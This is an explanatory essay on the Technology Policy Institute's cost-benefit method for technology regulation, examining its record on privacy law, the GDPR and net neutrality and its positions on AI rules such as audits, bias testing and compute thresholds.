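# The Technology Policy Institute's economic approach to AI regulation

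## How does the Technology Policy Institute decide whether a technology rule is justified?

The Technology Policy Institute (TPI) is a small think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies the economics of innovation and technology regulation. Its staff have worked on broadband, internet privacy and competition since 2007, and in recent years they have applied the same method to artificial intelligence. The method is cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a rule's expected benefits and costs to society, compared with what would happen without the rule. TPI's *Our Mission* states the core of this approach, which is that government should intervene "only when markets fail and when proposed solutions will demonstrably improve society's well-being."

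Two economists, Thomas Lenard and Scott Wallsten, set this approach. Lenard ran TPI for its first nine years. Wallsten, who had been there from the start, succeeded him in September 2016, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Scott Wallsten Named TPI President* (2016). Wallsten had earlier been economics director for the Federal Communications Commission's National Broadband Plan. Two younger colleagues appear often in the Technology Policy Institute's list of its own writing on AI, Sarah Oh Lam, a senior fellow with a law degree and a doctorate, and Nathaniel Lovin, a research analyst.

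The Technology Policy Institute (TPI) is small. Cause IQ's *Technology Policy Institute (TPI)*, a page of tax data, lists seven employees for 2022, and Grantable's *Technology Policy Institute* puts 2024 revenue at just under $2 million. AI is a small part of TPI's output. In 2026, the topic menu beside its *Top Ten Tech Policy Principles to Promote Innovation* (2016) showed 55 items on AI, including podcasts and blog posts, compared with 403 on broadband and 154 on privacy and security. Most of the evidence of how TPI thinks therefore comes from older policy debates.

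### The steps

The method developed in papers about personal data. Lenard and Rubin (2009), in *In Defense of Data*, argued that regulators should act only if a market is working badly and the benefits of a new measure outweigh its costs. (Paul Rubin was an economist at Emory University and a TPI senior fellow.) In *The Big Data Revolution*, Lenard and Rubin (2013) asked first whether there is a market failure and evidence of harm to consumers and, if so, whether there is a remedy whose benefits can reasonably be expected to exceed its costs. Later TPI texts add steps between and after these two questions, making five in total.

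The analyst first identifies the market failure, a situation in which voluntary exchange produces a worse result than could be achieved. Different kinds of market failure call for different remedies.

Monopoly is a familiar justification for regulation. A town's only broadband provider can charge more than it could if it had a competitor. In *Tech Policy Recommendations for the Next Administration*, Wallsten, Lam and Lenard (2024) recommend that regulators count satellite, 5G and fixed wireless as competitors before concluding that a town has only one provider.

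Missing information is another kind of market failure. Borrowers know more about their own finances than lenders do. A lender who can't tell good risks from bad charges everyone more, so the good risks leave and the market can break down. Lenard and Rubin see more data as a remedy, so they distrust rules that restrict it.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. For example, criminals can hijack a cheap home camera with weak security to knock a stranger's website offline, and neither the camera's maker nor its buyer pays for the damage. Some scholars see much of the data economy this way. Ben Shahar, a legal scholar, writes of "data pollution" and would borrow remedies from environmental law.

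Basic research has a related problem, since a company that pays for a discovery can't keep all of the gains from it. TPI's answer is public funding. In their 2016 principles, Wallsten and Lenard propose steering federal research spending toward work that private firms are least likely to fund.

TPI's wording of this first step has changed over time. In 2013, Lenard and Rubin asked for a market failure *and* evidence of harm. In 2014, Lenard's *Big Data and Consumer Privacy in the Internet Economy* told the Commerce Department that the threshold question was evidence of a market failure *or* consumer harm. By 2024, Wallsten and colleagues wrote simply of "demonstrated problems." The choice of word can decide a case. If every camera of one brand shipped with the same password and nobody had yet broken in, the market would arguably have failed already, because buyers can't see the flaw and outsiders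 bear part of the risk. A regulator could then consider a remedy under the 2014 wording, but would have to wait for evidence of harm under the 2013 wording.

Next the analyst asks whether existing law or competition already deals with the problem. In 2009 Lenard and Rubin left health records, financial records and children's data out of their study because Congress had passed separate statutes for each. For everything else they relied heavily on competition, citing AOL and Facebook, whose customers had punished them for breaking privacy expectations. Incentives inside an industry can also address a problem. Credit card companies bear most of the cost of card fraud, so they have good reason to fight it even without regulation.

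If a gap remains, the analyst compares ways of filling it, always including the status quo among the options. In his 2014 filing, for example, Lenard preferred targeting harmful uses of data to limiting what companies collect, which is the aim of privacy principles dating from the 1970s. He cited an example from Howard Beales and Timothy Muris, two former officials of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC's Do Not Call Registry lets companies keep phone numbers and targets unwanted calls. Economists distinguish ex ante rules, which set conditions before anyone sells or uses a product, from ex post rules, which punish harm or compensate for it after it occurs. Lenard's preference was closer to an ex post rule, such as a penalty for misusing data, than to an ex ante limit on collection.

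Then comes the estimate of benefits and costs. The entry that TPI's economists care about most is opportunity cost, or what people give up by a choice, including products that nobody makes because a rule discourages them. Lenard and Rubin accused privacy advocates of treating privacy as a "free lunch." Their favorite counterexample in 2013 was Google Flu, a service built on old search queries. Researchers had tested 450 million models and found 45 search terms that could reveal an outbreak a week or two before official reports did. Had the law confined those queries to the purpose for which Google first collected them, there would have been no such service and no one to miss it. (A footnote in the same paper concedes that Google Flu seemed to overestimate the start of the 2013 flu season. It is hard to price a lost product when it is hard to price one that exists.)

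Wallsten and colleagues would use a separate analysis, not this total, to determine who gains and who loses. A rule that takes $10 from each of a million poor households and gives $11 to each of a million rich ones passes the efficiency test, but a politician may still openly reject it on other grounds.

The last step is to evaluate the rule after it takes effect. In their 2016 list, Wallsten and Lenard ask the government to build evaluation into a program's design and not to penalize agencies for finding that a program doesn't work. For cases where the government does intervene in industry, the 2024 recommendations add sunset provisions, which end a program on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it.

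### The sum

Written out, the estimate looks like this:

**net benefit = harm avoided + other benefits − compliance cost − value of products lost**

In a hypothetical example that is not TPI's, a rule costs companies $200 million a year in compliance and keeps $300 million worth of products off the market. It prevents 10% of some yearly harm and has no other benefits. If the harm is $3 billion a year, the rule prevents $300 million of it at a cost of $500 million, so society loses $200 million. If the harm is $6 billion, the rule prevents $600 million of it and society gains $100 million. The rule breaks even when the harm is $5 billion a year.

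The answer differs between the two cases only because the estimate of the harm differs, which is the best argument for TPI's practice of demanding measurement before legislation. Changing the other estimates can also reverse the answer. Without the $300 million in lost products, the rule has a net benefit of $100 million even when the harm is only $3 billion. The figure for lost products is usually the least certain in the calculation because it estimates the value of products that never existed.

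### Precaution

Precautionary regulation restricts an activity because it could cause serious harm, before anyone has demonstrated that it does. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom a critic of the idea quotes in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), says its many versions all hold that regulators should guard against potential harms "even if causal chains are unclear." Some versions also shift the burden of proof. A Hawaii AI bill, which Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes with alarm, would require innovators to show that their product does no harm.

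There is a serious case for this. Evidence of harm arrives after the harm does, and money can't always repair the damage. Leaked medical records, for example, can't be made private again. Companies also know far more about their products than regulators do, so putting the burden on companies gets the evidence from the people who have it. Delay can also do harm. *The Dual Imperative* (Carvão, 2024), a Harvard Kennedy School paper, discusses the harm to society from leaving AI unregulated and calls the choice between innovation and regulation a false one.

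TPI's economists oppose precautionary regulation, including for AI. In November 2024 Wallsten and colleagues urged the incoming administration to avoid precautionary rules that "attempt to prevent theoretical harms without evidence," because such restrictions "can stifle beneficial innovation." They wanted governments to track AI's effects, including bias, and to act on problems that appear. In 2013, before the AI boom, Lenard and Rubin similarly argued that any limit on harmful uses of information will also catch beneficial uses, and that an uninformed regulator in a new market is much more likely to stifle innovation than to do good.

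TPI's formula leaves room for precaution. A one-in-ten chance of a $6 billion harm has an expected cost of $600 million, which an analyst can include in the sum like any other figure. TPI's threshold question rules out precaution because it can end the inquiry before anyone does the arithmetic. It also treats two kinds of guess differently, since a feared harm that nobody has observed fails the test but a lost product that nobody has observed counts as a cost.

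A defender of TPI could reply that guesses about lost benefits are better grounded than guesses about harms. Decades of data-driven products give some idea of the benefits a restriction on data would forgo, whereas many of the feared harms have no record. That is a fair answer for credit scoring, but it is weaker for newer technologies, which have little record of either benefits or harms. Writing about the most advanced AI systems in a 2026 TPI post, *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, Wallsten himself said that the frameworks needed to evaluate decisions about AI development "don't yet exist."

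### What gets counted

Critics often complain that cost-benefit analysis gives too much weight to whatever is easy to measure. A company can add up what it spends on lawyers, software and staff time to comply with a rule, and send the figure to the regulator. The benefits of a privacy or safety rule are harder to measure because they often consist of preventing harm to people who will never know they were spared. If an analyst counts only what has a price, the rule looks worse than it is.

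Some of TPI's own writing supports this. In 2014 the FTC published a report on data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information, and warned of advertising that "some consumers may find troubling." Lenard answered that the report presented no evidence of actual harm. If harm means lost money or a denied loan, he had a point. But unease also harms the person who feels it, and economists can roughly estimate its value, for example by asking people what they would pay to avoid it. The 2024 recommendations similarly call for agencies to focus on "quantifiable economic impacts rather than aspirational goals."

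The reply is that the largest costs, such as products that were never built, are hidden too. Ben Shahar, who would regulate data much as governments regulate factory smoke, writes that the cost of protecting privacy is "rarely studied," an admission that carries more weight than it would from an opponent of regulation. Wallsten and colleagues add that agencies tend to be biased toward the policies they like, and ask for methods that outsiders can reproduce.

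So the bias could go in either direction, depending on the rule, and the errors don't necessarily cancel out. When both the benefit and the cost are unknown, the net benefit could fall anywhere in a wide range, which a single figure doesn't show.

### Who pays

TPI relies on contributions, many from companies with a stake in the rules it studies. A copy of its 2013 tax return in Siviq's *Technology Policy Institute*, a page in a database of nonprofit filings, lists 19 named contributors, including Amazon, AT&T, Comcast, Facebook, Google and Verizon. Comcast gave $200,000, about 15% of TPI's revenue that year. AT&T gave $50,000 and Amazon $25,000. More recent grants in the Cause IQ data include $200,000 from NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, and $25,000 from NetChoice, which represents internet companies.

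In *Working the Refs*, the Tech Transparency Project, a critic of the industry, counted 58 groups that had taken money from all three of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and argued that many of them give the companies "reliable cover." All three companies donated to TPI in 2013.

The Technology Policy Institute (TPI) describes its research as "independent" and "rigorous," and its home page carries the motto "Rigorous. Trusted. Objective." These assurances don't limit how much one donor may give or specify who chooses the topics. The stronger points in TPI's favor are that the NCTA grant was for general support rather than a particular paper, that company funding is common in this field, and that TPI's donors don't all want the same thing. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that often wants more regulation, also accepts company money and notes that some of its supporters may disagree with its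 positions. Among TPI's donors, cable companies and web companies spent years on opposite sides of net neutrality, the rules that forbid internet providers to block or slow lawful traffic or to charge for delivering it with priority.

On privacy, though, their interests were more alike. The 2013 list also includes Experian, the credit bureau, and in December of that year Lenard and Rubin published their defense of big data, with several pages on the merits of credit scoring. The timing doesn't show that Experian influenced any of it. Donors can also affect which subjects a think tank studies without changing its figures, and tax returns wouldn't reveal that. Outsiders can, however, check whether TPI's conclusions about privacy law and net neutrality held up after governments acted.

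## What did this method conclude about privacy law and net neutrality, and has the evidence held up?

TPI's economists opposed most new limits on companies' use of personal data, as well as federal net neutrality rules. In both cases, they expected the rules to do consumers more harm than they prevented. Governments then adopted both kinds of rules. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and the United States had strong net neutrality rules from 2015 to 2018. Some of TPI's expectations can therefore be compared with what happened.

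### The search for a failure in the market for data

Lenard and Rubin defined privacy as withholding information, so more privacy means less information for the market to use. They then asked whether companies were collecting more information than consumers would want.

One possible reason is that consumers don't know what companies collect. The legal scholar Daniel Solove had argued that people would share less if they knew. Lenard and Rubin replied that, if so, a company could win customers by advertising its privacy protections. They also argued that people who suffered harm would look for its cause, so consumers' ignorance about their data is "itself evidence of a lack of harm."

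This is a weak inference. Someone whose card number is stolen usually can't tell which company lost it. Customers can also punish AOL or Facebook by leaving, but nobody signs up with a credit bureau. Most of the roughly 147 million people whose records hackers took from Equifax in 2017 had never chosen to deal with the company.

Lenard and Rubin thought that the externalities of data were mostly good ones. Many people can use the same information without using it up, so its benefits spread beyond the company that gathered it, and markets tend to produce too little of it. Limits on reuse would make the shortage worse. In 2013 Lenard and Rubin cited a Food and Drug Administration study that used the records of 1.4 million Kaiser Permanente patients to show that the arthritis drug Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. (Health records already had their own federal privacy statute by then, so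 the case also suggests that a law can protect data and still leave room for research.)

Their best numbers are on consent. Under an opt-out rule, a company may use data unless the customer objects. Under an opt-in rule, it must ask first. A consultant told the FTC that one firm would lose about 5% of its participants under opt-out and about 85% under opt-in. When the phone company US West called its residential customers to ask for consent, 29% agreed, at a cost of $20.66 per customer who said yes.

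Lenard and Rubin drew on a standard argument about bargaining. If bargaining took no time or money, the default wouldn't matter, because whoever valued the data more would end up with the right to use it. Since bargaining does take time and money, the law should give that party the right from the start. They believed that companies valued the data more than consumers did, so they favored opt-out, but they gave no dollar figure for either side. The consultant's numbers don't settle which side valued it more. They imply that about 80% of people would keep whichever default they were given, which is evidence of inertia but not much evidence of what they want.

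Their forecast that few people would opt in later proved right. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and by most industry counts a majority refused. The reason they gave for the forecast seems weaker, because Apple's prompt made users choose, though refusing had no visible downside for them.

The evidence on harm was thinner. In 2013 Lenard and Rubin reported that the share of Americans hit by identity fraud had been flat since 2005, while yearly losses had fallen from an average of $29.1 billion in 2005–2009 to $19.6 billion in 2010–2012. The number of data breaches had risen slightly but stayed roughly constant relative to online sales. Dividing by sales is a reasonable way to measure the risk of a single purchase, but it is wrong for a cost-benefit analysis because the benefit of a security rule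 depends on the total harm it prevents. Lenard and Rubin conceded that the data were "far from complete," and in some years the breach databases gave the number of stolen records for only 30% of incidents.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Benefits from Information Collection Outweigh Costs* (2011), a press release for a paper by Rubin and Michael Hammock, nonetheless announced that the benefits of online data collection "greatly outweigh any costs or risks." But nobody at TPI had yet tried to measure people's taste for privacy. Peter Swire, a law professor whom Lenard and Rubin quote, had warned in 2003 that analysts tend to leave such "soft" variables out of their calculations.

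### What people would accept for their data

*How much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?* (Prince and Wallsten, 2020) reports an attempt to measure how much people value privacy. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for the study, which Wallsten conducted with Jeffrey Prince, an economist at Indiana University. They ran online surveys in the United States, Germany, Mexico, Brazil, Colombia and Argentina, with separate questionnaires about the respondent's wireless carrier, bank, smartphone and Facebook account. Each questionnaire had two versions, and they ordered 325 completed copies of each version in each country, or 15,600 in all.

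People give unreliable answers when asked outright what their privacy is worth, so Prince and Wallsten used a discrete choice survey. Each respondent answered ten questions, choosing among three or four packages each time. One package might pay $3 a month and let the carrier sell the customer's browsing history, while another might pay $1 and keep the history private. The choices show how much money people would need to give up each kind of privacy.

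The statistical model gives every package a score, and the higher the score, the likelier people are to choose it. The value of keeping a kind of data private is then:

**monthly value = points lost by sharing the data ÷ points gained from one more dollar**

As a hypothetical example, if sharing browsing history lowered the score by 0.85 points and each extra dollar a month raised it by 0.20, keeping that history private would be worth $4.25 a month.

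The results below are in US dollars per month, adjusted for differences in price levels between countries. Where more than one questionnaire covered a type of data, the figure is an average.

| To let a company… | Six-country average | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| share bank balance | $8.44 | $4.99 | $15.43 |
| share fingerprint | $7.56 | $6.13 | $5.86 |
| read texts | $6.05 | $4.91 | $8.01 |
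| share cash withdrawals | $5.80 | $3.03 | $13.42 |
| share contacts | $4.92 | $5.11 | $8.64 |
| share browsing history | $3.75 | $4.25 | $4.84 |
| share voiceprint | $3.56 | $3.18 | $4.12 |
| share friend network | $2.63 | $2.87 | $7.57 |
| share location | $1.82 | $1.85 | $3.05 |
| send ads by text | −$0.07 | $1.14 | $1.83 |

(One summary table in the paper swaps the German and Mexican values for friend networks. The value here comes from the detailed results.)

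Germans put the highest value on privacy overall, mainly because they placed a high value on keeping their bank data private. Women valued privacy more than men, and older people generally valued it more than younger people, but income made no consistent difference. Half the respondents first read a statement about the benefits of letting outside companies use data, and it barely changed their answers. A follow-up from the Technology Policy Institute, *Citizens Around the World Have Similar Data Privacy Preferences, At Least Relatively*, reported that people in different countries rank types of data in much the same order. *Do People Around the World Care Where Their Data Are Stored?* (Prince and Wallsten, 2023) applied the method in seven countries to whether data are stored at home or abroad.

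The ranking is more trustworthy than the largest dollar amounts. The packages paid at most $4.25 a month in the United States or €4.25 in Germany, yet the German value for a bank balance comes to €11.88. Reaching that figure requires assuming that people would treat payments far above the range they saw like payments within it. The choices were also hypothetical, since nobody received money or gave up data.

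The low price respondents put on receiving ads gives some support to Lenard and Rubin's argument that advertising does little harm. In Colombia, people would even have paid to receive ads. But respondents were pricing ads sent by text message, and they put a separate, higher price on the browsing history that companies use to target ads.

Calculating a law's benefits from these values takes several more steps. Prince and Wallsten say their figures estimate "the gross, but not net, benefits" of privacy rules. Americans wanted $1.20 a month to let a smartphone share their location. If a ban on this sharing also made driving directions worse, and people valued good directions at $2 a month, the ban would leave them 80 cents a month worse off. It may also be wrong to sum the values for different types of data, because someone who has already given up a contact list may care less about giving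 up the friend network.

A law also rarely stops all sharing. Suppose a consent rule led one in ten customers to keep a browsing history private that the carrier would otherwise have sold. If that privacy is worth $4.25 a month to each of them, the gain averages about 43 cents a month across all customers. On the other hand, the survey leaves out harm to third parties. A contact list holds other people's numbers, and the person who sells it has no reason to count their loss. The survey also doesn't measure the value of legal rights, such as the right to correct or erase a record.

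The study still improved on TPI's earlier work by quantifying something Lenard and Rubin had mostly inferred from behavior. Prince and Wallsten published a version in the *Journal of Economics & Management Strategy* in 2022, again reporting the highest values in Germany.

### Europe's experiment

TPI has published little of its own on the effects of the GDPR. The 2020 paper suggests that strict protections may make more sense in Europe, given how much Germans value privacy, which is a mild verdict from an institute that had spent a decade opposing such rules. It also objects that privacy regulations "have not included cost benefit analyses," which is slightly overstated. The European Commission's 2012 impact assessment predicted savings of €2.3 billion a year from replacing many national laws with one, although an estimate of saved paperwork falls well short of a full cost-benefit analysis.

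Most of TPI's other commentary comes from its June 2022 podcast *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*. Wallsten said that talk of a "win, win" should always raise suspicion. Lenard asked what benefits a privacy law could have that consumers' behavior doesn't reveal, and whether a better-designed law could deliver the same benefits at a lower cost.

Their guest, an economist at the University of Minnesota, had just published a study, independent of TPI, with three colleagues in Europe. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

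Waldfogel told TPI that the disappearances mattered little because hardly anyone used those apps. He was more worried about the new apps that were never launched. A developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds its cost, and the GDPR raised the cost and lowered the revenue. If developers could predict success, only unsuccessful apps would be abandoned, but if success were pure luck, halving the number of launches would also halve the number of hits. The data were closer to the second case, as the number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. From this the economists estimated that consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, would eventually fall by 32%. That estimate comes from a model and describes the long run, when smaller generations of apps have replaced all the old ones.

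This is very close to the harm Lenard and Rubin had warned about, but the study has no control group. The GDPR covers any app with European users, wherever its developer is, so the economists couldn't find a set of apps it didn't cover.

Kollnig and Binns, two Oxford computer scientists, offered another explanation in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022). They argued that Google had removed many of the apps in a purge of outdated and low-quality software announced in late 2017. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, but it had been shrinking at a similar rate before.

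Waldfogel answered on the podcast that "fragmentary" data from Apple also showed more exits and fewer launches. A survey of 650 German developers supports him more directly. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. So the GDPR probably did deprive consumers of some useful apps. The estimate that a third of apps exited is hard to defend after the Oxford critique, and the 32% loss is also doubtful, since Google's stricter review of new apps could account for part of the fall in launches.

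A later study by Mert Demirer and three colleagues, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), has a better comparison. It used records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European firms with similar American ones. The European firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15%, as if the law had made data about 20% more expensive.

None of these figures includes the benefits. An economist counting costs would treat a 26% cut in stored data as a loss of useful material, but a privacy regulator may see it as the purpose of the law, because thieves can't steal data that a company never kept. Waldfogel said that his paper shows a cost and doesn't show that the law is bad. In *Privacy, Consumers, and Costs* (2002), the privacy consultant Robert Gellman complained that business studies counted only one side, and pointed out that companies also lose sales when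 customers don't trust them.

The evidence of benefits is modest so far. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary from the bureau that issued the app study, says the law made apps less intrusive, but Janßen and colleagues add that this partly continued an earlier trend. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), an earlier paper by Kollnig, Binns and others, compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found only limited change in tracking by outside companies. Kollnig and Binns's critique reduces the estimated harm from the GDPR, but this earlier finding also reduces one of the law's main benefits.

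European officials have since concluded that parts of the law cost too much. In May 2025 the Commission proposed to excuse most firms with fewer than 750 employees from keeping certain records. In November 2025 it proposed broader changes, including a narrower definition of personal data and fewer mandatory breach reports. Privacy groups objected that these changes would weaken basic rights. The proposals fit TPI's complaint about compliance costs, especially for small firms, but the Commission presented them as simplification and kept the law's basic structure.

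### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules are ex ante because they ban deals such as paid priority before anyone has shown that a particular deal hurts consumers. TPI's economists preferred to rely on antitrust and consumer protection law, which can punish harmful deals and leave harmless ones alone. They also feared that limiting prices would discourage providers from building better networks.

Supporters of net neutrality usually answer that a start-up whose traffic gets low priority can't wait years for an antitrust case, and that nobody will miss a service that never got going. This is TPI's own argument about products lost before anyone sees them, except that here the internet provider causes the loss.

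TPI's main evidence on net neutrality came from a different policy, unbundling, which makes a telephone company rent its lines to rivals at a regulated price. In *Net Neutrality, Unbundling, and their Effects on International Investment in Next-Generation Networks* (2009), Wallsten and Stephanie Hausladen studied 27 European countries from 2002 to 2007 and found that those with more unbundled lines per person had fewer fiber connections per person. They saw a parallel with net neutrality, which in effect sets the price a website pays an internet provider for delivery at zero.

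The parallel between unbundling and net neutrality is loose. Unbundling lets a rival take the customer, but under net neutrality the provider keeps its customers and can still set their monthly bills, so the effect on investment could be much smaller. Fiber was also rare in most of Europe at the time, and a country with good copper lines might have had both more unbundling and less need for fiber.

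Later researchers studied net neutrality directly and disagreed about its effect on investment. Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues, in *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks* (2022), used data from 32 mostly rich countries for 2000 to 2021 and estimated that the rules cut fiber investment by 22% to 25%. Christopher Hooton, in *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* (2020), found that the American rules of 2010 and 2015 had no effect on investment. Hooton had been chief economist of an internet industry trade group that favored the rules. Countries choose when to adopt net neutrality, often while changing other telecom policies, so the 32-country estimate may include some effects of those changes.

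The FCC voted to repeal its net neutrality rules in December 2017, and the repeal took effect in June 2018. If the rules had been holding back a great deal of investment, spending should have jumped. USTelecom, an industry group, reported that broadband companies invested about $80 billion in 2018, a few billion more than in 2017, and about $78 billion in 2019. These figures count against a large and immediate effect, but they don't rule out a small one, since companies plan networks years ahead and may have expected the rules to return.

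The worst fears of net neutrality supporters didn't come true either. Providers did not start selling the web in packages like cable channels. But researchers led by David Choffnes at Northeastern University found that American wireless carriers were slowing down video from some services, though some of this had begun while the rules were in force. The repeal also didn't show what would happen without any rules, because California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018 and began to enforce it in 2021.

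The FCC voted in April 2024 to restore the federal rules, but a federal appeals court suspended them before they took effect and struck them down on January 2, 2025. The judges held that Congress had not given the FCC the power to regulate broadband this way, relying on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The ruling gave TPI's side the outcome it wanted and left state laws like California's in place, but the court did not decide whether net neutrality reduces investment.

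## What does TPI say about rules for AI products and services?

TPI's economists ask the same questions about AI, but their texts on it are shorter and draw on less evidence than their work on privacy or broadband. They advise measuring what AI products do, relying on existing law in the meantime, and writing new rules only for problems that the measurements reveal. Their fullest statement of this position is a seven-page filing from March 2025. In a 2024 podcast, TPI's hosts discussed their doubts with someone who wanted more oversight.

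### The case for audits

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, was the guest on the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman* (2024). She had just spent 18 months at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, where she was the principal author of a federal report on AI accountability. She started with existing law, under which the FTC can act if a company uses AI to deceive customers. The legal standard is the same as for any other deception.

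Goodman said the problem is that regulators often can't see what happened. The developer of a hiring system may have bought its training data from someone else and may not know how employers use the system. The employer may not know how it works, and a rejected applicant may not know that it exists. She therefore wanted companies to document and disclose how their systems operate, and outside auditors to check them. She also wanted a database of failures that occur after release, and a team of government experts who could help agencies in different fields.

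In TPI's terms, this argument is about missing information, and much of the remedy is to give information to agencies that already have the power to act. That makes the remedy harder for TPI to dismiss than a ban.

Lenard asked how any of this differed from the long debate over privacy. Goodman called it "more evolution than revolution" and said several old risks now interact along a chain of companies. Oh Lam asked whether product liability and the FTC's consumer protection powers already covered these risks. She also asked whether the public comments on the report had mentioned productivity, since the report dealt mainly with risks.

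Lenard pointed out that nobody can audit a system without a standard. Goodman agreed, saying that auditors were writing their own criteria or checking only whether a company had met the risk level it set for itself. She compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse. She also doubted that technical standards bodies should decide how much reliability to give up for fairness, because that is a value judgment.

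Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post the results. Researchers at Cornell and elsewhere checked 391 employers and found only 18 posted audits. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so nobody knows how many of the other 373 broke it. An economist at TPI could fairly say the rule has costs and little benefit, and Goodman could fairly reply that this is because it lacks clear standards and capable enforcers.

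### The Action Plan comments

Later in 2024, in their advice to the incoming administration, Wallsten and colleagues asked antitrust agencies not to slow AI innovation. They also wanted "clear limits on surveillance applications" when the government uses AI, but offered no evidence of harm to justify this ex ante limit. Nor did they give a reason for treating government differently, though a good one is that people can't switch to a competing police force.

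In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. In *TPI Comments on Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin (2025) replied that "very little evidence exists about what and even whether to regulate." They told the government to look for market failures and unpriced externalities, but did not endorse any example in AI products. They doubted that private companies were underinvesting in AI research and suggested that firms might turn out to have invested too much. They repeated TPI's support for publicly funded research and took no position on copyright.

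The comments are more useful on particular rules, such as Idaho's definition of generative AI, which covers "any algorithm or model" that produces text, pictures, sound or video. Read literally, that includes a program that fills in form letters. A vague definition can impose costs on products that lawmakers did not intend to regulate.

Wallsten and colleagues also objected to rules that apply to a model because of the computing power used to train it. President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, both used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The comments call the number arbitrary and prefer measures of the outcomes that policymakers fear. (A footnote gives the unit as operations per second. The threshold actually counts all the operations in a training run, however long the run takes.)

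Their account of the European Union's AI Act is less reliable. They wrote that it prohibits activities considered "high risk" without evidence of harm, but the Act bans a short list of practices, such as some forms of social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, including hiring software, if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the developer assesses its own compliance. The Act is still precautionary and may cost too much, but for hiring software it is closer to Goodman's proposals than to a ban. The comments do credit the Act with stricter rules for more critical uses and with "sandboxes," where companies can test products under supervision.

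TPI's most developed argument is about bias. It accepts that AI can produce biased results and asks whether they are worse than a human's decision would have been. It also asks what incentives developers have to fix the bias and which measurements would reveal it. TPI would have policymakers consider a remedy only if the bias persists or developers don't work to correct it.

Comparing AI with people is sensible, since a rule that blocks a flawed hiring system may leave the decision to a worse recruiter. But the average error rate can miss a new kind of harm. Suppose recruiters at five companies each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, independently of one another. All five then reject about one qualified applicant in 3,000. If the companies instead buy the same software, which wrongly rejects only 10% but makes the same mistake every time, the error rate halves, yet all five reject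 one qualified applicant in ten. The difference would be smaller in practice, because real recruiters share some prejudices and companies adjust their software. A useful measurement would still have to track applicants across employers.

The comments mostly recommend research. TPI wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to help develop ways of evaluating AI, and it wants the government to collect evidence of both benefits and problems. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which filed its own Action Plan comments on the same day, is known for a more formal version of the test, called the error-cost framework. This framework favors the rule with the lowest total cost from stopping useful conduct, permitting harmful conduct and administering the rule. It therefore weighs wrongly permitting a harm against wrongly blocking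 a product, which TPI's demand for prior evidence doesn't always do.

### How far the privacy analogy goes

Several of these arguments come from TPI's work on privacy. In 2014 Lenard wanted regulators to target harmful uses of data rather than its collection, and in 2025 his colleagues wanted them to target harmful outcomes rather than computing power. Lenard and Rubin had warned about products that privacy rules would prevent, and the Action Plan comments say policymakers must weigh any restriction on AI against the innovation it might prevent.

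The warning about lost products is plausible for AI. The GDPR studies suggest that a broad law can discourage new apps and make data more expensive to use, and a similar AI law might also lead a company to drop a product. But the comments cite no study of this kind and don't estimate the value of any product lost to an AI rule. TPI concedes that there is "scarce evidence about how various policy approaches might affect AI development." If so, the claim that early rules will stifle innovation is also a forecast with little evidence to support it.

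The idea that markets will correct themselves applies less well to hiring software. Lenard and Rubin counted on customers to punish companies that violated their privacy, but employers buy this software, and applicants aren't party to the sale. A wrongful rejection is therefore partly an externality in TPI's sense. Employers have some reason to care, because they lose good workers and may face discrimination suits, but they rarely learn anything about the applicants they reject.

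Measurement is easier with AI than it was with privacy. A tester can submit the same job application twice, changing only the name, and repeat this thousands of times. Nobody can do that to a human recruiter without the recruiter noticing. But the tester needs access to the system, and a company with an embarrassing result has little reason to grant it. Wallsten and colleagues don't say who would make companies cooperate, so a policy of measuring first may need a disclosure rule to get any measurements.

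TPI's preference for ex post enforcement runs into the same problem. TPI also favored this approach for net neutrality, where violations were easier to detect because there were only a few large internet providers and outside researchers could test for slowed traffic from an ordinary phone. But thousands of landlords and employers can use a private scoring system, and outsiders usually see neither the score nor the reason for it.

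### AI agents

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a task, such as booking a trip, with little supervision. In PYMNTS's *Does Agentic AI Require New Policy Frameworks?* (2025), Oh Lam and Lovin ask whether agents need entirely new rules or whether frameworks built for earlier systems can handle them. They see new policy challenges in the loss of human oversight, particularly when agents work with one another and nobody is watching in real time. The earlier March 2025 comments, which Oh Lam and Lovin also signed, don't discuss agents.

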